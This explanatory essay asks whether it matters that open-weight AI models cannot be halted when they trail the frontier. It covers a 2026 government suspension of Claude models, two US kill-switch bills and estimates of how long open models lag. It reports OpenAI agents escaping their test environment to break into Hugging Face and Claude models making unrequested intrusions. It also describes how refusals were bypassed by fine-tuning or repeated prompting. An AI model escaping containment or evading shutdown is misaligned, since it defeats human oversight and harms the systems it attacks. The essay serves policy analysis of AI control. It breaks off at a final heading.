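# Does it matter that released AI models cannot be switched off, if they trail the frontier?

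## What an emergency halt is and why copied model weights escape it

An artificial intelligence model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mainly of a very large file of numbers, called weights, which its developer produces by training on text and other data. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, or shares them only with companies that host the model, and sells its use as a service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. An emergency halt is an order or action that stops the running, training or use of named AI systems within hours or days, and halt capacity is the practical ability to carry out such a halt on a given model. Someone usually has halt capacity over a closed model, but nobody has it over every copy of an open-weight model that many people have downloaded.

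People disagree about whether the loss matters, mainly because the most capable models are closed. The frontier means the most capable models at a given date, released or not, and open-weight models trail it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, puts the gap in hacking skill at four to seven months. Some people hold that an emergency would come from the frontier, which runs in a few data centers that a government can shut down, so stray copies of weaker models matter little. Others answer that downloadable models follow so closely that a shutdown gains only a few months. A third group argues that an incident may well start from a downloaded model. A fourth doesn't want any central authority to hold an off switch.

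### What happens when a model runs

OpenAI published two models in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has 116.8 billion weights in a file of 60.8 gibibytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's drive. Training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years for a single chip. Running it takes only one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller model runs on systems with 16 gigabytes.

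To run the model, a computer copies the file from disk into the memory of its chips. Software splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns them into numbers. The chips pass these numbers through the model's layers (36 in the larger OpenAI model), combining them with the weights at each layer to calculate the next token of the answer. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process, which engineers call inference. When the model works as an agent, other software carries out the actions its output specifies, such as running a command or sending a request to a website.

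No step in this loop requires the developer. A running model is a process on particular chips, and it ends when someone kills the process or cuts the power. The weights file remains on the disk, and any other suitable computer can load it. Switching off a model therefore requires ending the running processes and preventing anyone from starting new ones. A developer that keeps its weights private can do both because it controls the file.

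The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, ranks release options by openness, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to published weights and then weights with training data and code. Many people call every downloadable model "open source", although most developers publish neither the data nor the training code. This difference hardly matters for a halt, which depends on whether the weights have left the developer's control.

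### Where a halt can act on a hosted model

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer or its hosts control, so the developer can close one account, tighten a filter, bring back an earlier version or stop answering all requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then reverted to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

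Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, carried out a full halt on June 12, 2026. It had released Claude Fable 5 three days earlier and had given a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, it received a US government directive to suspend access by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The legal scholar Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law stops machines in operation, that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. To comply, the company disabled both models for all customers, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Access came back in stages, and on July 1 Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 worldwide with a new filter against the bypass technique that had prompted the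 directive.

Anthropic disputed the government's grounds, and the order affected far more people than it named. Yet the episode shows that such a halt is feasible, because one company's compliance was enough to withdraw a model it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The halt was also reversible, which reduces the harm from a mistaken halt.

An authority can act on the hardware in a data center without going through the developer's software. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers consider placing large training runs in specific data centers and setting up a direct line to the operators, who can then shut off the hardware immediately on request. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list the tools that governments would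 need for a coordinated halt, and judge it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down an AI system that stays inside data centers.

The harder task can be finding which hardware to shut off. Strong systems run across many machines and so cannot be shut off at a single point, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the main site from which people download open-weight models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and by Perez's account OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. Since then, Axios reports, OpenAI has required responders to pause any activity that triggers a monitoring alarm unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

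A halt can also stop a training run, before a model exists or before it improves further. Barnett and colleagues distinguish the capacity to restrict training from the capacity to restrict inference and post-training, the later rounds that refine a model. They do so because a stop on training comes too late if a dangerous model already exists, and authorities then have to target the machines that run it.

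Halt capacity depends on more than technical means, and it is incomplete even for hosted systems. Perez finds that no AI-specific law in the United States gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation. The AI Kill Switch Act would fill that gap, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. Perez also had two language models independently code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases of fraud, deepfakes and biased scoring mostly lacked someone with clear authority to act, while cases with vehicles, robots and agents mostly lacked the technical means. This record is weak evidence of how a government would behave in an emergency, but it is a reason not to assume that halt capacity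 was complete before a release gave it up.

### Why a downloaded copy is out of reach

Suppose a woman has downloaded OpenAI's larger open-weight model to her own machine, and OpenAI or a government now wants to stop every copy.

She runs the model on her own hardware without an OpenAI account, so the company cannot see her requests or ban her, and may not know she exists. AISI points out that monitoring, automatic classifiers that screen requests, and user bans all require control over access to the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights.

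OpenAI also cannot send her copy a correction or a command to stop. When a developer changes a closed model on its server, every user gets the change with their next request. A file of weights has no such channel, and it works on a machine with no internet connection. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that there is no way to roll back all existing copies of published weights, or to ensure that all of them receive safety updates. Many users count this as a benefit. AISI lists it among the attractions of open-weight models, since a model that the provider cannot change or retire is a dependable base to build on.

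A developer could try to build in a stop before publishing, by training the model to refuse certain tasks or supplying a filter with the weights. But Casper and colleagues note that anyone who has the model can trivially disable an external filter, and can undo trained refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Users have already produced thousands of text models specifically to remove safeguards. Sometimes fine-tuning isn't even necessary. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. A built-in off switch would also be under the control of whoever holds the model, so there is little reason to expect it to last longer than the other safeguards. Researchers are working on models that resist fine-tuning and models that run only on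 particular hardware, which might change this, but in July 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated the technological readiness of both as low.

Hugging Face or GitHub, a code-sharing site, can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. It does not stop a motivated person from finding a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. OpenAI's larger model had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone when Casper and colleagues wrote, and people commonly modify open-weight models and pass them on across several jurisdictions. A model has proliferated once so many parties hold its weights that no one can withdraw every copy. Even if the woman in the example obeys an order at that point, this removes only one of many copies.

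The remaining way to stop her is through her hardware. If she rents chips in a data center, whoever controls that data center can cut her off. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) stresses that anyone who wants to run open weights at scale still needs specialized chips, which typically sit in centralized clusters and cost more than most actors can afford. A halt can therefore still reach the large, visible users of a copied model, but it is less likely to stop small, hidden ones. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid authorization. These would in principle extend a halt to downloaded copies, but only on machines that contain such chips.

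To find a rogue AI system that has spread, Barnett and colleagues consider tracing its internet address to the machines it runs on. This may work if the system occupies a few data centers, but it could be effectively impossible if many copies run on home computers or a botnet of hijacked machines. As last resorts, they suggest further research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and pervasive cyber weapons. They do not know whether any of these would work, and the first two would also cut power or disable electronics for everyone nearby.

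A stop on the training run does nothing at all here, because the training is over.

AISI lists four things that the developer of a closed model can do and the publisher of weights cannot: detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find holes in them, control who has access, and withdraw the model. It wrote in July 2026 that after release "these options are lost permanently". Only withdrawing the model, and to some extent controlling access, counts as a halt. The other two are routine work in running a hosted service. AISI was writing about people who misuse models for cyberattacks, not about systems that act without direction, but a copy is equally hard to withdraw in either case.

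There is wide agreement that open release is irreversible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) described it that way, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the resulting risks as a shared international interest. OpenAI acknowledged in its model card that it could not add safeguards or revoke access after release. Lawmakers have faced the same limit. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Perez notes that the duty covered modified versions of a model only if the developer controlled them.

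### Before release, and after a theft

Before an open-weight model is released, an emergency halt can work on it exactly as on a closed model, because the developer normally trains it in a data center and controls every copy. Once the developer uploads the weights and others begin to copy them, this is no longer possible. Decentralized training, in which many scattered computers share the work, could remove the chance to halt a model even before release. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes a possible fully peer-to-peer network that would have no obvious point at which to intervene.

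A halt can also fail when weights are kept closed, because someone may steal or leak them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though research suggests that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief who kept the weights secret would create far fewer copies than a public release does, but the stolen model could be a frontier model, and its developer could not switch that copy off.

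## The view that halting frontier data centers is enough

Some people accept that nobody can recall a downloaded model, but deny that this matters much. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. New dangerous capabilities appear first in frontier systems.
2. Frontier systems run in a few known facilities, under companies that a government can order to stop.
3. Weaker models are already public and have not caused a catastrophe.
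4. A halt over the frontier facilities therefore covers the emergencies that matter.

The argument assumes only that an event grave enough to justify switching off AI systems within hours would involve abilities that no downloadable model has yet. If so, a developer who publishes weights well behind the frontier loses the ability to switch the model off, but nobody would have had reason to use it. The argument still holds if open-weight models do some harm. Criminals may well use them for fraud or routine hacking, and police and security teams can deal with that as they deal with other crime.

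Lawmakers mostly assume these steps without arguing for them. In August 2026 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, urged Congress to pass his *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) that year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies. His office published the remarks as *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). The same day, it reposted an opinion article, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), which holds that frontier models become better at breaking free of controls as their other capabilities grow. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In a statement from his office, Obernolte says the bill focuses oversight on the largest developers and the most advanced models.

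The claim about known facilities has better technical support, since Barnett and colleagues judged it relatively straightforward to shut down a system that stays inside data centers. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, relies on the same claim even though he opposes such halts. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece against the suspension of Claude Fable 5, he argues that an export control works only on something that exists in one place, and that the capabilities in question were becoming available elsewhere.

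Weaker public models have not caused a catastrophe, and the FRONTIER Act in effect turns this observation about the past into a rule. An official would set a threshold of computing power so that the law covers models that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that do not. Emergency orders could not apply to a model below the threshold.

### Two bills aimed at the frontier

Both bills date from July 23, 2026. The draft of the Kill Switch Act is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion by what proved to be OpenAI's agents (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). The sponsors cited the break-in to support a bill that had already been drafted.

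The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, which could stop a training run as well as a public service. The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer.

The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do one of the following in that incident:

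- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order before any harm occurs, based on a preliminary determination. The order lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. To keep the halt in place, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which expires after 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding and lasts at most another 90 days. The developer can apply for a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order and must get a decision within 30 days of applying, but no court can block the order at this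 stage except on constitutional grounds. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators face up to ten years in prison.

Unless the Secretary specifies otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the named model. These include versions that have been fine-tuned, merged with another model, or quantized, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory. The order also covers models later trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs.

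Under a separate clause, an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. On the plain wording, then, an order would cover all the altered copies that follow an open release, but it would not bind someone who downloaded the weights months earlier and runs a fine-tuned copy at home, because she is not acting in concert with anyone.

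The Act would be more useful against an open-weight model before its release. The Act's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so while a developer still controls every copy, the Secretary could forbid it from publishing the weights.

The AI Kill Switch Act gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. It applies to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at current US cloud prices. The Act covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and took in at least $500 million in revenue from such technology in the previous calendar year.

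These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. After an incident, the Secretary could order any of these steps in proportion to the incident's seriousness. Under the bill, the Secretary would also consider rules for milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version. The bill lists no power over training and sets no expiry date for orders. A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

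The Homeland Security Secretary could act only after something had gone wrong, unlike the Commerce Secretary under the FRONTIER Act. The qualifying incidents are interference with a lawful shutdown, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The bill excludes anything that happens within red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) or other structured testing. It could be argued that this exclusion covers the Hugging Face break-in, the case that the sponsors cite, because it began in a test. But the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs, so the Secretary would probably win that argument.

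The two bills could also conflict if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, as the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office confirms. Another law could create an exception only by expressly referring to that procedure, and the Kill Switch Act does not refer to it.

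Neither bill has become law. PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, lists the Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 and shows it still gaining cosponsors in October 2026. The published text of the FRONTIER Act is the version introduced, with the bill number still blank.

An obvious criticism is that neither bill would stop an open model hosted by someone other than its developer. The FRONTIER Act binds the developer, who has no control over the copies. The Kill Switch Act binds operators, which might include a large cloud company that hosts other developers' open-weight models, but only if it takes in $500 million from such technology. The bill does not cover smaller hosts or anyone who runs a model purely for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes.

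The size thresholds also leave out many of the models. OpenAI's larger open-weight model took 2.1 million chip-hours to train, which would have cost $100 million only at about $48 an hour, several times what cloud companies charge. Homeland Security could broaden the definitions somewhat, because the bill requires it to update them every year and to consider how developers make weights available. Broader definitions would cover more companies, but would not give any of them control over a copy on someone else's machine.

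People who hold the frontier-first view can accept all of this, because they think the models a data center halt would miss do not need to be stopped in an emergency. Whether the gap matters depends on whether they are right about how capable a model must be to cause an emergency.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government had carried out such a halt six weeks before the bills appeared. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad or hand over to foreigners. The department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on a single company, with no period for public comment. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips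 to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The letter cited two provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let it require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither provision fits easily, because the letter covered foreigners from every country and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export.

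*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, adds that users receive answers to their prompts but never the weights or source code, so it is hard to identify what Anthropic would have exported. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to have the order set aside.

The same essay mentions that the regulations exempt widely disseminated software and that Anthropic might have relied on the exemption. It would fit published weights much better than a hosted service, so the law that stopped Fable 5 might not apply to a model that anyone can download.

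By Rozenshtein's account, Anthropic withdrew both models within hours of receiving the letter. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The halt was fast partly because there was no prior check on the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review. Security experts protested the order, and the department received a letter of questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published.

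The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed this. Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless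 coding requests.

A halt in a real emergency might not go as smoothly. Anthropic objected but complied at once, the model did not resist, and no attack was under way. The order also left the company free to keep training other models.

### How well the steps hold up

The Fable 5 case bears on the claim that new dangerous capabilities appear first at the frontier. Anthropic ran other models on the tasks in the Amazon report and found that many less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Krikorian reports that Moonshot released a coding version of Kimi K2.7 under a permissive license in the week of the ban. If these results are right, the government halted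 a frontier system over something people could do with a model they had downloaded.

Anthropic had a strong interest in this finding, and its tests covered only the behavior in the report. It also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, so the general claim may well be true. But officials with little time may not be able to tell a new ability from one that is already public, and halting frontier data centers does not contain an ability that is already public.

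The facilities are known, but they belong to more companies than the argument suggests. Fable 5 ran on Anthropic's own services and also through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so if Anthropic had refused to cooperate, an authority would have needed all three hosts to act. Several developers also work at the frontier. Krikorian cites a simulated multi-step cyberattack, used by AISI as a test, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, in three. The June order left GPT-5.5 running. Halting the whole frontier would require orders to every developer near the top, and an American order would have little force against a developer in China.

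An authority also has to find out in time that something is wrong and whose system is responsible. A FRONTIER Act order must name the developer and the model, and a Kill Switch Act order goes to the company whose system caused the incident. Until OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, no official could have known where to send an order. Anthropic then reviewed its tests and found three intrusions by Claude models since April. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is slow when a halt is supposed to end the emergency within hours.

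Supporters can reasonably reply that the government can order a halt because of what testing reveals, as it did with Fable 5, without waiting for an attack. The FRONTIER Act would make warnings from testing more likely. It would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a licensed outside assessor. The assessor would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. But an assessor can report only the dangers that testing reveals, and OpenAI was testing its models when they escaped.

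Theft would undermine the argument more completely, because a thief who copies a frontier model's weights can run it outside the known facilities with no lag. If the thief publishes the weights, the frontier model becomes a proliferated one. The FRONTIER Act treats theft of weights as a critical safety incident that developers must report, and it requires large developers to publish how they protect their weights. The Kill Switch Act counts a system's unauthorized access to its own weights as a loss of control. But under both bills, the halt order goes to the developer. The developer would shut down its service, but the thief would still have the model, and lawful users, including those who use it for defense, would lose it.

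No theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed up to December 2025, so supporters of the frontier-first view can treat the risk of theft as a reason to guard the laboratories better, but not in itself as a reason to keep weaker models closed. However, anyone who says that a frontier halt is enough is relying on that security to hold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* doubts that data centers can withstand some attackers.

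The argument's least secure step is its reliance on the good record of weaker public models. That record covers the models released so far, and each new release adds a stronger one that nobody can withdraw. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could also become too high. As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, so a future model could match today's frontier and still fall below the threshold. The Act requires officials to consider such improvements when they review the threshold, but it lets them only raise it.

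Even if every step of the argument holds on the day of a halt, open-weight developers can keep working while the frontier systems are off. The halt then contains the emergency only until open-weight models match the systems that were shut down.

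## The view that a frontier halt buys only a few months

Suppose a closed model turns out to have a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help, and a government switches it off. If open-weight models usually trail closed ones by L months, someone will publish weights with the same ability about L months after the closed model came out, and nobody will be able to recall them. On this view, a halt only delays the arrival of a dangerous model that no one can switch off.

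The argument assumes that the danger comes from an ability, which other developers can reproduce. It is weaker if the danger comes from a fault in one particular system. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were skilled at hacking, but they also attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. An open-weight model with equal skill might lack that fault. Someone who intended harm could still misuse it, but it would cause a rogue AI incident only if it also misbehaved.

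Parts of this argument are easier to find in print than the whole. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement on open-weight models, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that nobody can withdraw released weights, and that Chinese developers can come within a few months of the American frontier by training on the outputs of American models. He did not conclude that halts are futile. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei also accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down on their own. An essay in Times Higher Education comes closer to the conclusion that halts are futile, although it concerns filters on closed models, not halts. It argues that gatekeeping works only while the gatekeepers have a monopoly on capability, and that holding the gate shut "no longer buys very much".

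### Counting the months

The time that a halt gains depends on three quantities. L is the lag, which researchers usually count from the release of a closed model to the release of the open-weight model that matches it. A closed model also exists for some time before its release, while the developer tests it, and k is the length of that period. The delay, d, runs from the day the developer finishes the model to the day of the halt. If open-weight developers carry on as usual, their matching model appears k + L months after the closed one is finished, so the halt leaves

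usable time = L + k − d.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that released models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. AISI estimates a lag of up to seven months in hacking skill. The table shows the usable time in months for both lags, assuming the developer held the finished model for two months before release (k = 2).

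| When the halt comes | d | L = 4 | L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day the developer finishes the model | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| One month before release | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Release day | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Two months after release | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Four months after release | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Six months after release | 8 | −2 | 1 |

A negative number means that weights at the dangerous level have already been public for that long.

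A halt three days after release, as with Claude Fable 5, would leave almost the whole lag. Slow discovery would use up much more of it. If an authority learned of a dangerous ability three months after release, about as long as Anthropic took to find the first of its models' intrusions, it would have one month left if the lag L were four months, and four months left if L were seven.

Changing k can also change L. If a developer keeps a finished model back for an extra month, k rises by one. But followers who do not rely on that model will still reach its level on the same date, so L falls by one and the total stays the same. Holding a model back gains time only to the extent that followers learn from the released version.

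The FRONTIER Act's provisional order (45 days) and final order (90 days) would together keep a model off for 135 days, or about 4.4 months. Suppose the halt began on release day. If L, the time until a matching open-weight model appears, were four months, that model would appear about two weeks before the final order expired. If L were seven months, the Secretary of Commerce would have to renew the final order once to keep the model off until then, for a total of 225 days, or 7.4 months.

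Further renewals could then be harder to justify. Once anyone can download a model that gives the same help with a weapon, the Secretary could hardly find again that the help is not publicly available. The Secretary could still rely on the bill's other grounds, but would be restricting one system while the public had an equally capable one.

### If only the leading closed laboratories stop

A halt by the United States alone would probably leave the followers free to continue, since several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Each month of the halt would take about a month off the American lead, and the FRONTIER Act's 135 days would use up a four-month lead. This helps explain the political resistance to any slowdown. Kumari reports that President Trump opposes one, arguing that the United States must not lose its lead over China.

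The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does. He especially doubts that China, after catching up, would push the frontier much further. If he is right, open-weight models might catch up with the halted systems but would not quickly pull far ahead, and the United States would risk less by stopping than the length of its lead in months suggests.

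The formula also treats the followers' speed as fixed, and a halt would change it. Let s be their speed during the halt as a share of their usual speed. The usable time becomes

(L + k − d) ÷ s.

Followers would need eight months to close a four-month lag if they slowed to half their usual speed, and a little over three if they sped up by a quarter.

The main reason to expect a slowdown is that followers would lose access to the frontier model's outputs. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. This takes much less computing power than training from scratch, and Amodei said in his July statement that it lets Chinese companies build better models than their supply of chips would ordinarily allow. Switching off the stronger model ends the supply of new answers, but followers keep the ones they have already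 collected.

Nobody knows how much this would slow them. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), judged Moonshot's strongest model "somewhat distilled", which suggests that distillation helped but was far from the only source of its progress. In a policy essay on US–China competition, Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop both distillation and the evasion of chip export controls. That lead would be several times the present lag. But both measures would take time to work, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from them. A sudden halt would cut off distillation but take away no chips, so its effect would probably be smaller. Amodei wants protections against distillation and model theft to accompany any slowdown, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express, 2026). If those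 protections were already in place, L would be longer on the day of a halt.

The effect also depends on what the authority halts. If an order stops only training, the frontier model stays on sale and followers can keep collecting its answers. If the order covers only one developer, followers can still use its competitors' models. During the June suspension, for example, they could still collect strong answers from GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8.

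A halt would also help open-weight developers in some ways. Customers who lose a closed service would need a replacement, and many might move to companies that host open-weight models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes a software executive who says companies are already using open-weight models more because the flagship closed ones cost too much. A halt would give them a stronger reason to switch, and the extra revenue could pay for more training.

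Freezing the frontier would not help followers reach it sooner, because L already measures the time they take to reach a fixed level. But when they reached it, their open-weight models would equal the best systems anywhere, whereas normally the closed developers have moved on by then.

Epoch AI's scores allow a rough estimate of how long open-weight models would take to catch up with a halted frontier. The best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of eight points since January. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on January 27, scored 148.2, and its successor Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on April 20, a gain of about 1.2 points a month. At that pace, closing an eight-point gap would take six and a half months, longer than the current lag of four months. The lag is the time since the frontier was at the level open-weight models have reached now, but the time a halt buys depends on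 how long they need to reach the frontier's current level. They need longer if the frontier has recently risen quickly.

This estimate is based on two models' scores, and the uncertainty in each score is larger than the difference between them. Progress also comes in jumps. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, cut its estimate of the gap from six to nine months, which was disputed, to about three to five months. An official planning a halt would do better to assume a range of several months than to rely on any single figure.

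### If every large training run and release stops

An international halt could also bind the followers, which would slow them sharply and extend the usable time in proportion. If they moved at a quarter of their usual speed, four months would become 16 and seven would become 28. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the signatories asked Washington to create international tools for deliberately slowing development if AI begins to advance beyond human control.

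Such a halt would have to cover releases as well as training. A follower may already have a finished model that it has not published, and a ban on new training runs would not stop it from uploading the weights. The halt could then give only days of usable time, however far followers trail the frontier on average. A ban on publication is more urgent than a ban on training if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability recallable.

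Even a halt that everyone obeyed would probably not stop the followers from advancing. A rule against large training runs has to limit computing power, and researchers would still look for ways to train better models within that limit. Suppose reaching the dangerous level now takes ten times the permitted computation. If better methods cut that requirement to a third each year, a permitted run could reach the dangerous level in about two years. If they cut it to a tenth each year, it would take one year. A longer halt would therefore need a falling limit, which would restrict more and more ordinary research.

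Some parties might not obey a halt. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* (2026) reports Amodei's warning that agreements with authoritarian governments must deal with the risk of secret violations. A model trained in secret does not change the number of months in the formula as long as its owner keeps the weights private, since the formula covers only published weights. The model could still be dangerous in its owner's hands, and fear of such a project could lead other countries to abandon the halt.

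In his July statement, Amodei argues that mandatory safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might join because it too has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this objection seems to apply to a pause by the United States or Anthropic alone. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party took part. Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would count against even a universal pause. They are weaker objections to an emergency halt of a few months, which would only delay the benefits.

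### If the weights are already public

When someone has already published weights at the dangerous level, the usable time is zero or less. Neither a halt on the closed model nor an international agreement to stop training can bring that ability back under control. A halt may still do some good, because people who used the hosted model would need suitable hardware or another host to continue, which would stop some of them and delay others. But, as after a theft, defenders would lose the closed model, while a well-equipped attacker could switch to the downloaded one.

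Public weights already provide some abilities but not others. The essay in Times Higher Education cites a joint assessment by the British and American governments, which found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models in offensive hacking, but that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting such operations. An authority could therefore still gain time against the most advanced attacks, but not against those that Kimi K3 can already carry out.

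Before ordering a halt, officials could give the strongest downloadable models the task that raised the alarm, to see whether a halt would gain any time. Anthropic did something similar after the suspension of Fable 5 and found that Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that result is right, the government could not have gained any time on that particular behavior, however quickly it acted. The check is less disruptive than shutting down a service for everyone, and it can be quick if the testers have the models ready.

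The estimated lag can also change within weeks. According to Axios, Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 ten weeks later. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465* that AISI's own estimate was six to ten months through most of 2025, before it fell to four to seven. An authority that relied on last year's estimate could order a halt believing it had much more time than it did.

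### What a few months are worth

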